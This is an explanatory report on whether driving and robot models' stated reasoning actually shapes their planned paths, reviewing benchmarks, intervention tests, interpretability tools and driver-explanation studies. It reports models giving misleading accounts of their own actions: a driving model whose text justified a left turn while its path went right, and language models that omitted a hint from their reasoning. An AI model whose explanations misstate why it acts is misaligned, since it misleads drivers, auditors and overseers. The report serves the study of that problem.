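Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether reasoning text affects the planned path. They presented DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples made from Motional's recordings of human driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons from a description of the scene and the path the human driver went on to take. Each sample keeps the images, the reasons and the data on the car's motion and route separate, so researchers can train a model with any of them left out.

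The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion weights. The table gives scores for plans covering three seconds. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's path. The closed-loop score rates how a simulated car drives when it follows the plan and other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
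|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route data | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Only motion and route data | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, without the car's past path | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning, without any motion or route data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version without images or reasoning did as well as the full one. Song and colleagues got a similar result with another model, LLaVA-1.6, which scored 92.2 in open-loop testing with everything and 93.0 with only motion and route data. OmniDrive's score still fell from 93.0 to 57.3 without the motion and route data, even though its developers had tried to reduce its dependence on motion data.

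The test has a weakness, because a model without images scored high on it despite being unable to detect a red light or a pedestrian. For most three-second periods, a car's speed, recent path and route are enough to predict roughly what a human driver will do. A model can therefore score well without seeing the road or reasoning about it, so the results leave open whether reasoning would help in the rare situations where the car has to depart from its recent course.

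The table also compares separately trained models. The researchers tested the full version more directly by replacing the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and letting it continue to the trajectory. The open-loop score fell from 92.6 to 92.4, and the closed-loop score from 92.4 to 92.2. Small changes in the path could have had little effect on the scores, but the scores should have dropped much further if the model had consistently followed the substituted decision.

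Song and colleagues also measured attention in a version trained with reinforcement learning. In the final layer, the trajectory part of the model's output gave 27% of its attention to the motion and route data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. They regard this as evidence of a near-complete disconnect between reasoning and planning. But 19% is a substantial share, and a reader could conclude from these figures alone that the reasoning mattered. The replacement test is better evidence because it measured the effect on the plan.

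### Why reinforcement learning did not restore the link

The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning would make the plan depend more on the reasoning. When they applied it to the full version, the scores fell slightly, to 92.3 open-loop and 91.7 closed-loop. Qwen2.5-VL, trained with reinforcement learning but without the earlier training on DriveMind, scored 77.8 open-loop with motion and route data but only 27.8 without them.

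The experiment rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correctly formatted output. None of these rewards depended on whether the plan followed from the stated reasons, so a model could score well by predicting the path from the motion data and adding text in the required form. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding accurate plans does not make a model use its reasons. It does not show what effect a reward for agreement between reasons and plan, like Nvidia's, would have.

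### Disturbing the motion data

Song and colleagues also proposed a test that developers can run without training new models. They add a small false sideways velocity to the motion data, leave the images alone and measure how far the end of the planned path moves. They then compare that distance with how far the false velocity would carry the car:

relative effect = distance moved / (δ × speed × time)

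where δ is the false velocity as a fraction of the car's speed. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a δ of 0.1 means a sideways velocity of 1 metre per second, which would carry it 3 metres to the side in three seconds. If the end of the planned path moves by 3 metres, the relative effect is 1.

The version of Qwen2.5-VL trained on DriveMind and then with reinforcement learning had a relative effect of 1.00 at a δ of 0.02 and 2.17 at a δ of 0.1. It reacted to the larger disturbance more than twice as strongly as it would have by just following the false velocity. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested without extra training, had a relative effect of 1.35 at a δ of 0.1.

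Some sensitivity to motion data is reasonable, because a planner needs to know how the car is moving and a still image does not show velocity. The overreaction is harder to justify. But this measurement is mainly evidence that the model relies on motion data, which it could do while also using its reasoning.

In a second version of the test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction. In every output they inspected from the reinforcement-trained model, the text still gave reasons for the manoeuvre that suited the images, such as a left turn, while the planned path went the other way. The text would therefore have misled a driver about which way the car was going to turn.

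The training experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and OmniDrive, while GPT-4o was used only in the disturbance test. Alpamayo was not tested, and its agreement reward might have led to different results.

### CausalDriveBench and the inserted reasons

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 and 12 other models. Ten of the 13 were driving models and three were general vision-language models. The 7,285 test questions covered street scenes in Boston and Singapore, and were based on whether each object was affecting the car, could soon affect it or was irrelevant. At an intersection, for instance, a green light might be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian on the kerb might become a reason to stop, and a parked car might have no effect.

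The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, is one of the general models. It answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which Nvidia built on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored only 36.9%. The researchers marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it, so a score below chance does not necessarily mean that a model reasons worse than guessing. The drop of 33.7 percentage points between the two models is still large.

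Chembu and colleagues suspect that the agreement reward contributed to this drop. It might have taught Alpamayo to write only the kinds of reasons that go with ordinary driving, which would not help with questions about unusual changes to a scene. Their hypothesis rests on a comparison of three models trained with different rewards, and they did not retrain any of them with another reward.

The researchers also measured how far each model's planned path was from the human driver's. Across the 13 models, this distance had almost no correlation with the share of questions a model answered correctly (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that any one model uses its stated reasons, because a better network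 might be better at both tasks.

The study's most direct evidence comes from one scene in which the car is accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five false versions: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red and the car must brake at once, the car should speed up, it should turn left, and it should turn right. If the reasoning controlled the path, the model would have produced five clearly different paths.

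The researchers tested inserted reasons on two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. With the images available, the inserted reasons did not noticeably change any model's path. OpenREAD began to respond to them when the researchers removed the images, and responded more when they also removed the record of the car's movement. Alpamayo did not respond even then. Its path also stayed the same when they removed its reasoning but kept the images and movement record.

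A car should arguably keep going if the text mentions a red light but the cameras show a green one. A fairer test would use scenes where the images leave the choice open, such as an obstacle that the car can pass on either side. This objection is weaker for Alpamayo, because the text had no effect even without images to contradict it. But a model without images is operating far from its training conditions, so its behaviour may not be typical. One scene is also very little evidence about how a model drives in general.

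Another part of the study suggests that words can affect Alpamayo's path if they come from outside the model. When the researchers asked the models to plan for a changed scene, for example one with a red light, Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo's in 34.0%. Alpamayo's path changed in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases, and some of its other changes may be due to the randomness that made Panda and colleagues' object rankings unstable.

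### Why agreement does not show that the reasons matter

Training can make a model's text match its actions without making either depend on the other. Suppose two cars each drive through 100 scenes, half with a red light and half with a green one. In the first car, the network detects the light, writes "stopping for the red light" or "continuing on green", and uses that text to plan its path. In the second, one part of the network writes the text and another part plans the path, both from the same images.

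Each car's text matches its action in all 100 scenes, so both get the full agreement reward. An engineer can tell them apart only by changing the text. If she replaces "continuing on green" with "stopping for the red light", the first car stops and the second keeps going, because the second car's text describes its driving but doesn't affect it.

A supervising driver can still reasonably use such text to predict what the car will do next if the text has matched the car's actions for thousands of miles. But as with an object head that the planner doesn't use, the match may fail in unusual conditions, when the driver most needs it.

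Agreement between the text and the path is even less helpful to an investigator. Nvidia presents the reasoning text as a way to make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". An auditor who reads thousands of sensible sentences with matching paths learns only that the two parts of the output are consistent. To learn whether the sentences give the reasons for the paths, the auditor has to change the text, and also the objects it mentions, and check whether the path changes.

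### Making the text necessary to the action

A designer could make the trajectory depend on the stated reasons by giving the planner only the words, without the language model's activations for those words, which also carry information from the images. But a car could not steer from words alone, because "slowing for a merging truck" does not specify where the lane runs or how far away the truck is.

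It would be more practical to have the text determine the decision and an ordinary planner work out the exact trajectory. Suppose the planner uses sensor data to generate 20 candidate trajectories, and in six of them the car slows down enough to let someone cross. If the text reads "yield", a simple program removes the other 14, and the planner picks the best of the six. Replacing "yield" with "keep speed" would then lead to a different trajectory. CW-Net similarly ties the trajectory to its stated reasons, but with numbers instead of words, because its reward layer receives only the concept scores.

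In this design the stated action affects the path, but the stated reason might not. The program would remove the same candidate paths for "yielding to the pedestrian on the left" as for "yielding to the cyclist". To make the reason affect the path too, the program could require the chosen path to leave a gap for the road user named in the text. An engineer could then replace the pedestrian with the cyclist in the text and check that the path changes to match.

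Hidden information is less of a problem with a fixed list of decisions than with free text. Nvidia's list has seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, and a label can include at most one of each. Counting "none" as an option for both, there are 72 possible combinations, so a label can carry only about six bits of information. A 40-token sentence could carry far more. For example, a network might learn to write "slowing" on dry roads and "decelerating" on wet ones. Concept scores can leak information in a similar way.

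The main drawback is that errors in the text become dangerous. If the text describes a red light as green, a car whose driving depends on its text could crash, whereas purely descriptive text would only give the passenger a wrong explanation. Designers could add a backup system that brakes regardless of the text, but the car would then sometimes brake for a reason that the text doesn't give, as the car in the CW-Net test did for the cyclist.

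Developers could also keep the present design and change the training. In scenes where several paths are safe, they could replace the text at random and reward the model for following the new version. This would reward dependence on the text, which the agreement reward doesn't do. Chembu and colleagues call more generally for designs that connect language to motion planning instead of running the two side by side.

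### When language models leave out a reason

Language-model agents, which use text to plan and carry out tasks on a computer, may depend on their written reasoning more than a driving model does, since a driving model doesn't need written steps to brake for a stopped car. A language model often cannot multiply two long numbers in one pass through the network, so it writes down intermediate results and uses them in the next step. If someone changes one of those results, the answer will probably change too.

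Even text that a model uses can leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for their answers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

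The hint experiment tests whether the text mentions a change to the input, while the driving experiments with inserted reasons test whether the action follows a change to the text. A car could pass either test and fail the other. For example, its actions might always follow its text, but it might also slow down for shadows that the text never mentions. Engineers could look for such omissions by adding a shadow to recorded scenes, selecting the scenes in which the planned speed falls, and counting how often the text mentions the shadow.

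## Reading and changing a network's internal activations

If a car slows for shadows but the text it generates never mentions them, engineers can look for the shadow in the network's activations. Their four main tools are linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which read the activations, and patching and steering, which change them and so serve as intervention tests. Researchers developed most of these methods on language models and have only recently applied them to machines that move. Most of this recent work is on robot arms, much of it in simulation.

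### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activations from one layer and computes

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

where the a's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers that the engineer trains, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, as in a concept layer. The output, p, is the estimated probability that some fact is true, for example that a pedestrian is ahead. The network's own weights stay fixed. Engineers keep the probe simple on purpose. A large classifier might work out the fact for itself, and its success would say little about what the network had computed.

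Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, investigated why small models fail simple questions about traffic. They used a driving simulator to create sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking. They trained probes on every layer of five models, one of them in two versions, using images with the pedestrian or other object at distances from 5 to 50 metres.

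Probes could detect a pedestrian from activations from the middle of the image-processing part to the last layer. No layer of any model explicitly encoded which way the pedestrian was walking, although the layout of the image-processing activations sometimes revealed it at short range. The probes' accuracy fell quickly with distance from the pedestrian.

In some cases the probe found the right answer in the activations, but the model gave the wrong one. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual failure when the probe cannot find the information either. The two failures need different repairs. The models in this study answered questions and did not drive, but a planner could fail in the same two ways.

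A poor probe score is harder to interpret than a good one, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A good score can also be misleading. If every pedestrian in the training images is on a crossing, the probe may learn to detect crossings instead. Using pairs of images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present reduces this risk.

### Sparse autoencoders

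A probe can find only what an engineer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method rests on the idea that networks store more features than they have units, so that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. The calculation is

z = f(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Dz

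where x is the list of activations, z gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. W, b and D are trained numbers, and f turns negative results into zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, setting the rest to zero.

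The reconstruction is never perfect, and even small errors can make the network perform worse. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, inserted autoencoders into GTRS, a driving planner that scores candidate trajectories, so that the planner used the reconstruction instead of the original activations. The version they chose had 256 features, 64 of them active at once, and captured 99.5% of the variation in the activations. With it in place, the planner's driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.497. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions, lane keeping, progress and other measures.

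Other versions of the autoencoder had larger effects. One that captured 98.1% of the variation scored 0.418, while one that captured 99.2% scored 0.552, which is better than the planner without an autoencoder. The missing one or two per cent evidently affects the driving, so an explanation based on the autoencoder's features describes a slightly different planner from the original.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied the robot-arm model π0.5. When they averaged its activations over 50 positions before applying an autoencoder, the reconstruction error was at most 5%, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. An autoencoder that processed each position separately avoided most of this drop in success.

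The features also come without names, so researchers usually look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and describe what those scenes have in common. Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that not every feature will correspond to a well-defined concept.

### Activation patching

An engineer can test whether the information at one place in the network affects the decision by copying activations from one run into another. She runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and stores the activations from the first run. She then repeats the second run, replaces the activations at that place with the stored ones, and lets the network compute the rest as usual.

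Suppose a car plans to slow by 12 mph on an open road where a bridge casts a shadow, and by only 2 mph when she edits the shadow out. One layer has three activations, and the later layers compute

slowing = 2a₁ + 20a₂ + 0a₃

She copies each activation in turn from the run with the shadow into the run without it. The last column gives the share of the 10 mph difference that each copy restores.

| Activation | With shadow | Without shadow | Slowing after copying | Share restored |
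|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 4 mph | 20% |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 mph | 80% |
| a₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 mph | 0% |

A probe could detect the shadow perfectly from a₃, but the later layers do not use a₃. Most of the shadow's effect on braking passes through a₂. If recordings from other roads show that a₂ is also high when the car is behind a stopped vehicle, the planner may be treating the shadow like a vehicle. Patching alone would not have suggested this, because it shows where the information is but not what it represents.

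The result of patching can depend on the direction of copying. If two activations are each enough to cause full braking, copying either one from the run with the shadow into the run without it produces full braking, but copying either one in the opposite direction changes nothing, because the other activation still causes the car to brake. Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur on the road, and the network may respond to these atypically.

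Each place needs its own run, so researchers often use a shortcut called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the two stored activations by the gradient of the output:

estimated effect = (a with shadow − a without shadow) × gradient

Two runs and one backward pass are then enough to give an estimate for every place in the network. The estimate is exact in the example above, where slowing rises in proportion to each activation. It can fail where the response has a threshold, just as a pixel that caused the braking can have a gradient of zero.

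Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the shortcut with full patching on two VLAs for robots. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but were almost uncorrelated for π0.5 (r = 0.089), so an engineer who used the shortcut to find the layers that matter in π0.5 would have been misled.

Their main experiment used 10,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations. They changed the instruction in five ways and patched in activations from runs with the original wording. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction, and especially to a reversed direction, such as "left" in place of "right". The models reacted much less when the instruction named an object that was not there. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object.

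The researchers compared every action with the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly went to the right-hand plate after the wording changed would appear to have made an error. The results show that the instruction affects the action, and in which layers, but they don't show whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

### A robot arm that repeats a recorded movement

Grant and colleagues ran a larger study of five VLAs for robots, with more than 420,000 trials. Probes on the late layers classified the type of instruction a model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy, but the robots' actions often did not reflect the difference. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally.

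The probe result is limited, because recognizing that an instruction contains "don't" is easier than representing the whole instruction. The models also did not always ignore their instructions. An empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene allowed several goals, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects gave more of a clue.

The researchers then applied patching to whole trials. They recorded π0.5's activations in two late layers while it did one task, and copied them back in at every step of a trial with a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 trials, its movements matched the recorded task more closely than the one it had been given. The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 were 52.1% and 57.0%, not counting steps where the two tasks called for similar movements.

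A physical arm running π0.5 behaved the same way. With copied activations, it did the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random changes of the same size, it did so once in 48 trials. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there.

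Grant and colleagues conclude that these models contain movement programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why such robots fail when an object's position changes slightly. But this arm did reach for the displaced object when no activations were copied. The copied activations came from late layers, where the network may already have turned the scene into a movement. Copying them would replay the old path even in a robot that normally tracks objects well.

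Better evidence for their explanation comes from tests they cite, in which other researchers moved objects slightly and π0.5's success rate fell to 38% or less. An engineer who patched the last layers of a driving network might likewise change the trajectory without learning why the network had produced the original one.

### Steering

Steering also changes activations, but it does not need a second run to copy from. In its basic form, the engineer picks a direction in the space of activations and adds it:

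new a = a + α × d

where d is the direction and α is the strength. She might calculate d by subtracting the average activations on clear roads from the average behind stopped vehicles. If adding d on a clear road makes the car brake, the later layers respond to that direction. She should also try random directions of the same size, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the driving.

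Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied a variant to robot arms in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, setting selected units to a fixed value. They chose units by their association with words in the model's vocabulary, such as "fast" or "slow", so they needed no new training data.

In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" units switched on than with the "slow" ones. The standardised effect ranged from −0.09 (negligible) to 1.42 (large), depending on the number of units and the strength of the intervention. This comparison is between two interventions, so it does not show that switching on the "fast" units made the arm faster than normal.

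Tests with a physical arm suggest it may not. The researchers steered another model, π0-FAST, in two tasks with ten runs per condition. Steering toward "low" produced the lowest movements and "slow" the slowest, but "high" and "fast" produced nearly normal ones. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers calculated how fast the steered ones would have been. Steering still had more effect than adding the same words to the instruction, and steering random units had little effect.

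Other steering methods multiply the activations instead of adding to them. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) applies a matrix at one layer to shift a robot's activations towards patterns from successful attempts. According to Grant and colleagues, this raised success rates in three VLAs. Such a method can help repair behaviour even if nobody knows what the patterns represent.

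### What researchers have tried on driving models

Research on planners for cars is more recent and much less extensive. Motzkus and Bernhard claim to present the first structured approach of this kind for end-to-end driving, and a paper from three months later also claims to be the first to use such techniques. None of the studies below tested its interventions in a car on the road.

Motzkus and Bernhard found groups of features that respond to a car ahead, to intersections and to straight roads. In one scene, the planner chose to go straight, and a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active but lowered that trajectory's score. As with named concept scores, an active feature is not necessarily a reason for the decision. Features for a car ahead also affected the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often stop at lights. If the planner relies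 on the car ahead, it might miss a red light when the road is empty.

The most practical finding came from a second planner, iPAD, whose features did not change when the researchers removed the rear camera's images. They concluded that the planner had not learned to use that camera, which engineers could not have seen from the trajectory alone.

They also switched off three features in GTRS that seemed harmful. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, with fewer collisions and fewer departures from the drivable area, though the car made less progress. This shows that the features affect the driving, but it is weaker evidence that these three were a specific fault, because choosing a different autoencoder changed the score even more. To isolate their effect, the researchers would need to compare this result with the results of switching off random sets of three features.

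Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner with a single front camera and trained autoencoders on its activations. The features fell into four groups that matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. However, the planner receives the route and its past speed as inputs, so the features may largely reflect those inputs. The camera image accounted for about a third of the variation in the features, including its combined effects with the other inputs.

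A better test used images that researchers had edited by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians. They noted which features rose or fell, then strengthened each of these features in other scenes. If a feature that rises at a red light helps cause the car to stop, strengthening it should increase braking. The direction was as expected in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.172. A driver who saw a "red light" feature become active on a display could therefore conclude very little about whether the car would brake.

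*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) reports the effect of changing how much attention the first Alpamayo model gave to the vehicle ahead in 50 simulated lane-change scenes. The strongest change moved the planned path by 17 centimetres on average, and by as much as 1.4 metres to the side in one scene.

Increasing the model's attention to the vehicle tended to shift the path towards it rather than away. The shift was small compared with the model's randomness. In three test scenes, two runs with different random seeds differed by about 3.2 metres on average, roughly 30 times the effect of steering, so the researchers had to use the same seed for both runs in each comparison.

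Alpamayo's stated reasoning never changed when Nagendra Prasad and colleagues altered its internal activations. They logged every step and found that the alteration had not reached the part of the model that writes the text. Without that log, the result could easily have been mistaken for further evidence that the model's text and trajectory are separate. Any test that changes activations needs such a check before a lack of effect can count as evidence.

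### How far the methods have come on language models

Several more years of work have made these tools more capable, as research on language models shows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They replaced parts of the model with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, then drew an attribution graph showing which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer.

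In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This intervention tested whether the model used the state as an intermediate step. An engineer would like to run the same kind of test with "shadow", "stopped vehicle" and "brake".

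Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only part of the computation. They also said that understanding a graph took a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team tested whether the autoencoders' features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and used less compute, and the team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In this test, the researchers already knew what to look for. Autoencoders may still help find things nobody thought of, such as a planner's response to shadows, which engineers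 could then monitor with a probe.

### Obstacles to a dashboard display

A carmaker that wanted to show drivers the reasons in a planner's activations would first have to decide how to present the part of a decision that the features don't explain. Suppose a display lists the five strongest features behind a braking decision, and together they account for 8 of the 12 mph. The other 4 mph might come from many weak features or from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The display could show "unexplained: 4 mph", which would be honest but wouldn't help a driver much. Showing only the five features would suggest that they were the whole reason.

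A feature's name can also be wrong. A feature may be most active in scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead and weaker, but still active, in scenes with dark shadows. Someone who looked at only its 50 strongest scenes would see vehicles in all of them and call it "stopped vehicle". A language model can write names faster, but it can make the same mistake if it receives the same 50 scenes. A better check is to use the name to predict how active the feature will be in new scenes, including those where it is weakly or unexpectedly active.

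Probes take far less computing time than patching. A probe on 384 activations, the number in Gagvani and colleagues' planner, needs only 384 multiplications and could easily run while the car is driving. Patching a network with 18 layers and 50 positions means testing 900 places one by one. At 99 milliseconds per run, Nvidia's figure for Alpamayo with reasoning, that would take about a minute and a half. The car would also need a second version of the scene, without the shadow, for comparison. A probe could therefore warn drivers in time to act, while patching is suited to engineers and investigators.

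The manufacturer may have to repeat much of this work after each software update. Training changes the weights, so the direction that stood for a stopped vehicle may afterwards stand for something slightly different. Some earlier findings may still hold. Häon and colleagues found that further training of π0-FAST mainly changed which robot actions its units favoured and had little effect on which ordinary words they favoured. They also warn that a unit associated with "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another. Unless the manufacturer retests it, a display that was accurate in one version of the software could become misleading in the next without any visible sign.

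All four tools need access to the network's activations and, in practice, usually to its weights. Wulff and Cangelosi could download both models they studied. An outside investigator studying a commercial car would have to get the weights from the manufacturer. A driver has no way to check a feature display and would have to trust the manufacturer's choice of features, names and tests.

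## What drivers, remote staff and passengers can do with an explanation

Even a faithful explanation helps people during a drive only if they can act on it in time. A supervising driver who sees a reason on the screen has to notice it, understand it, predict from it what the car will do next, and then brake, steer or leave the car alone. A passenger in a driverless car can make the same prediction but has no brake pedal, and remote staff may not be watching that car.

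An explanation might make people comfortable, raise their trust in the car, help them predict its behaviour, or help them take over successfully, and it can do one of these without doing another. Most experiments measure comfort or trust, usually with a questionnaire, but neither shows that a person could have prevented a crash.

### A time budget at 60 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph, or 88 feet per second. The vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stopped truck 440 feet ahead. The planner does not respond to the truck, and the screen changes from "following vehicle" to "road clear". Hard braking that reduces the speed by 22 feet per second every second would stop the car in 176 feet. That leaves 264 feet, which the car covers in three seconds, so the supervising driver has to start braking within that time.

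| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the screen has changed | 0.5 s | 44 ft |
| Look at it and read the message | 1.0 s | 88 ft |
| Check the road and conclude that the car will not brake | 0.8 s | 70 ft |
| Move a foot to the brake and press | 0.5 s | 44 ft |
| Brake to a stop | 4.0 s | 176 ft |
| Total | 6.8 s | 422 ft |

The times for the first four steps are assumed values for an alert driver, who stops 18 feet short of the truck. If the message appears half a second later, she hits the truck at about 23 mph. If she watches the road instead of the screen, she can skip the first two steps and stop about 150 feet short.

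During phantom braking, a driver who needs 2.8 seconds to read the reason and respond will press the accelerator after most of the slowdown has happened. The reason helps her more at the next bridge, just as the low cyclist score in the CW-Net test helped the safety driver at later stops.

A driver who takes over in time can still handle the car badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, a 2026 study of 41 people in a full-scale simulator, focuses on the first seconds after the driver resumes control because the risk is higher then.

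### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what a car should tell its driver when it brakes by itself. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, and the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The fourth group heard nothing.

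The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, missed traffic lights, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last measure differed significantly. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing the statement without a reason encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car was not controlling.

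That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only 16 drivers, and if the six measures were independent, there was roughly a 6% chance that at least one would show an effect this strong by luck. The automatic braking always worked, so the experiment did not test whether drivers could recognize a failure and take over.

Koo and colleagues report that the combined message led to the safest driving but also made drivers more anxious, annoyed or frustrated. The group that heard it averaged 15.57 on the emotional scale, compared with 11.75 for the group reported to have the best feelings. These figures fit the conclusion only if higher scores mean more negative feelings, but they write that higher scores mean more positive ones.

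The length of the message may have contributed. At 150 words a minute, a common speaking rate, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to say, while "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second. If the voice started a second before the braking, the car had been braking for nearly two seconds when the full message ended.

### When drivers want reasons and when they can use them

Drivers often want more information than they can handle. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study of 39 people, who preferred more information although it may have slowed their response to road hazards. A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, describes four experiments, two of them on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred being kept informed, but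 too much information overwhelmed them.

In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says that explanations raised trust only when they came before the action. This means the car's planner has to choose an action early enough for the car to announce it first. If a child runs into the road, though, the car should brake without waiting for the explanation to finish.

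According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), several studies found that people prefer explanations in risky situations to a constant flow of them. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues collected explanations for 1,103 driving clips, along with ratings of how necessary the explanations were, to study how the need varies with the situation and the type of driver. The preference for explanations in risky situations is hard for designers to meet, because those situations also leave the least time to read or listen.

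Fewer studies test whether an explanation improves people's understanding or predictions, as the CW-Net online study did. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that well-designed explanations helped drivers understand what was happening in unexpected situations and assess the car's behaviour accurately. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, cites evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding the most. These explain why the car did one thing instead of another, for example that it stopped behind a van instead of passing it because another car was coming the other way. A driver can then predict that their car will pass the next van if the road is clear.

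### Remote staff and the delayed link

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who advise cars in situations the software cannot resolve alone. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control*, the agents answer requests from a car's software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice.

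The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Agents therefore see the scene slightly late, and their replies take about as long to reach the car. At 30 mph, a car covers 13 feet during a round trip to a US centre and 22 feet during a round trip to one abroad. The agent's thinking takes much longer. If an agent needed only three seconds to look at the scene and choose a response, the car would travel another 132 feet, so remote staff are better placed to help a stopped car than to prevent a collision.

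An explanation could be more useful to remote agents than to a supervising driver, because they have time to read it while the car is stopped. Waymo's agents use camera feeds and other signals to work out why a trip has been interrupted. Suppose a car stops behind a parked van and doesn't go around it because its map marks the next lane as closed. If the agent's screen shows "blocked by vehicle", she will suggest going around the van, and the car may reject the suggestion because of the map. With a faithful explanation, she would have checked the map first.

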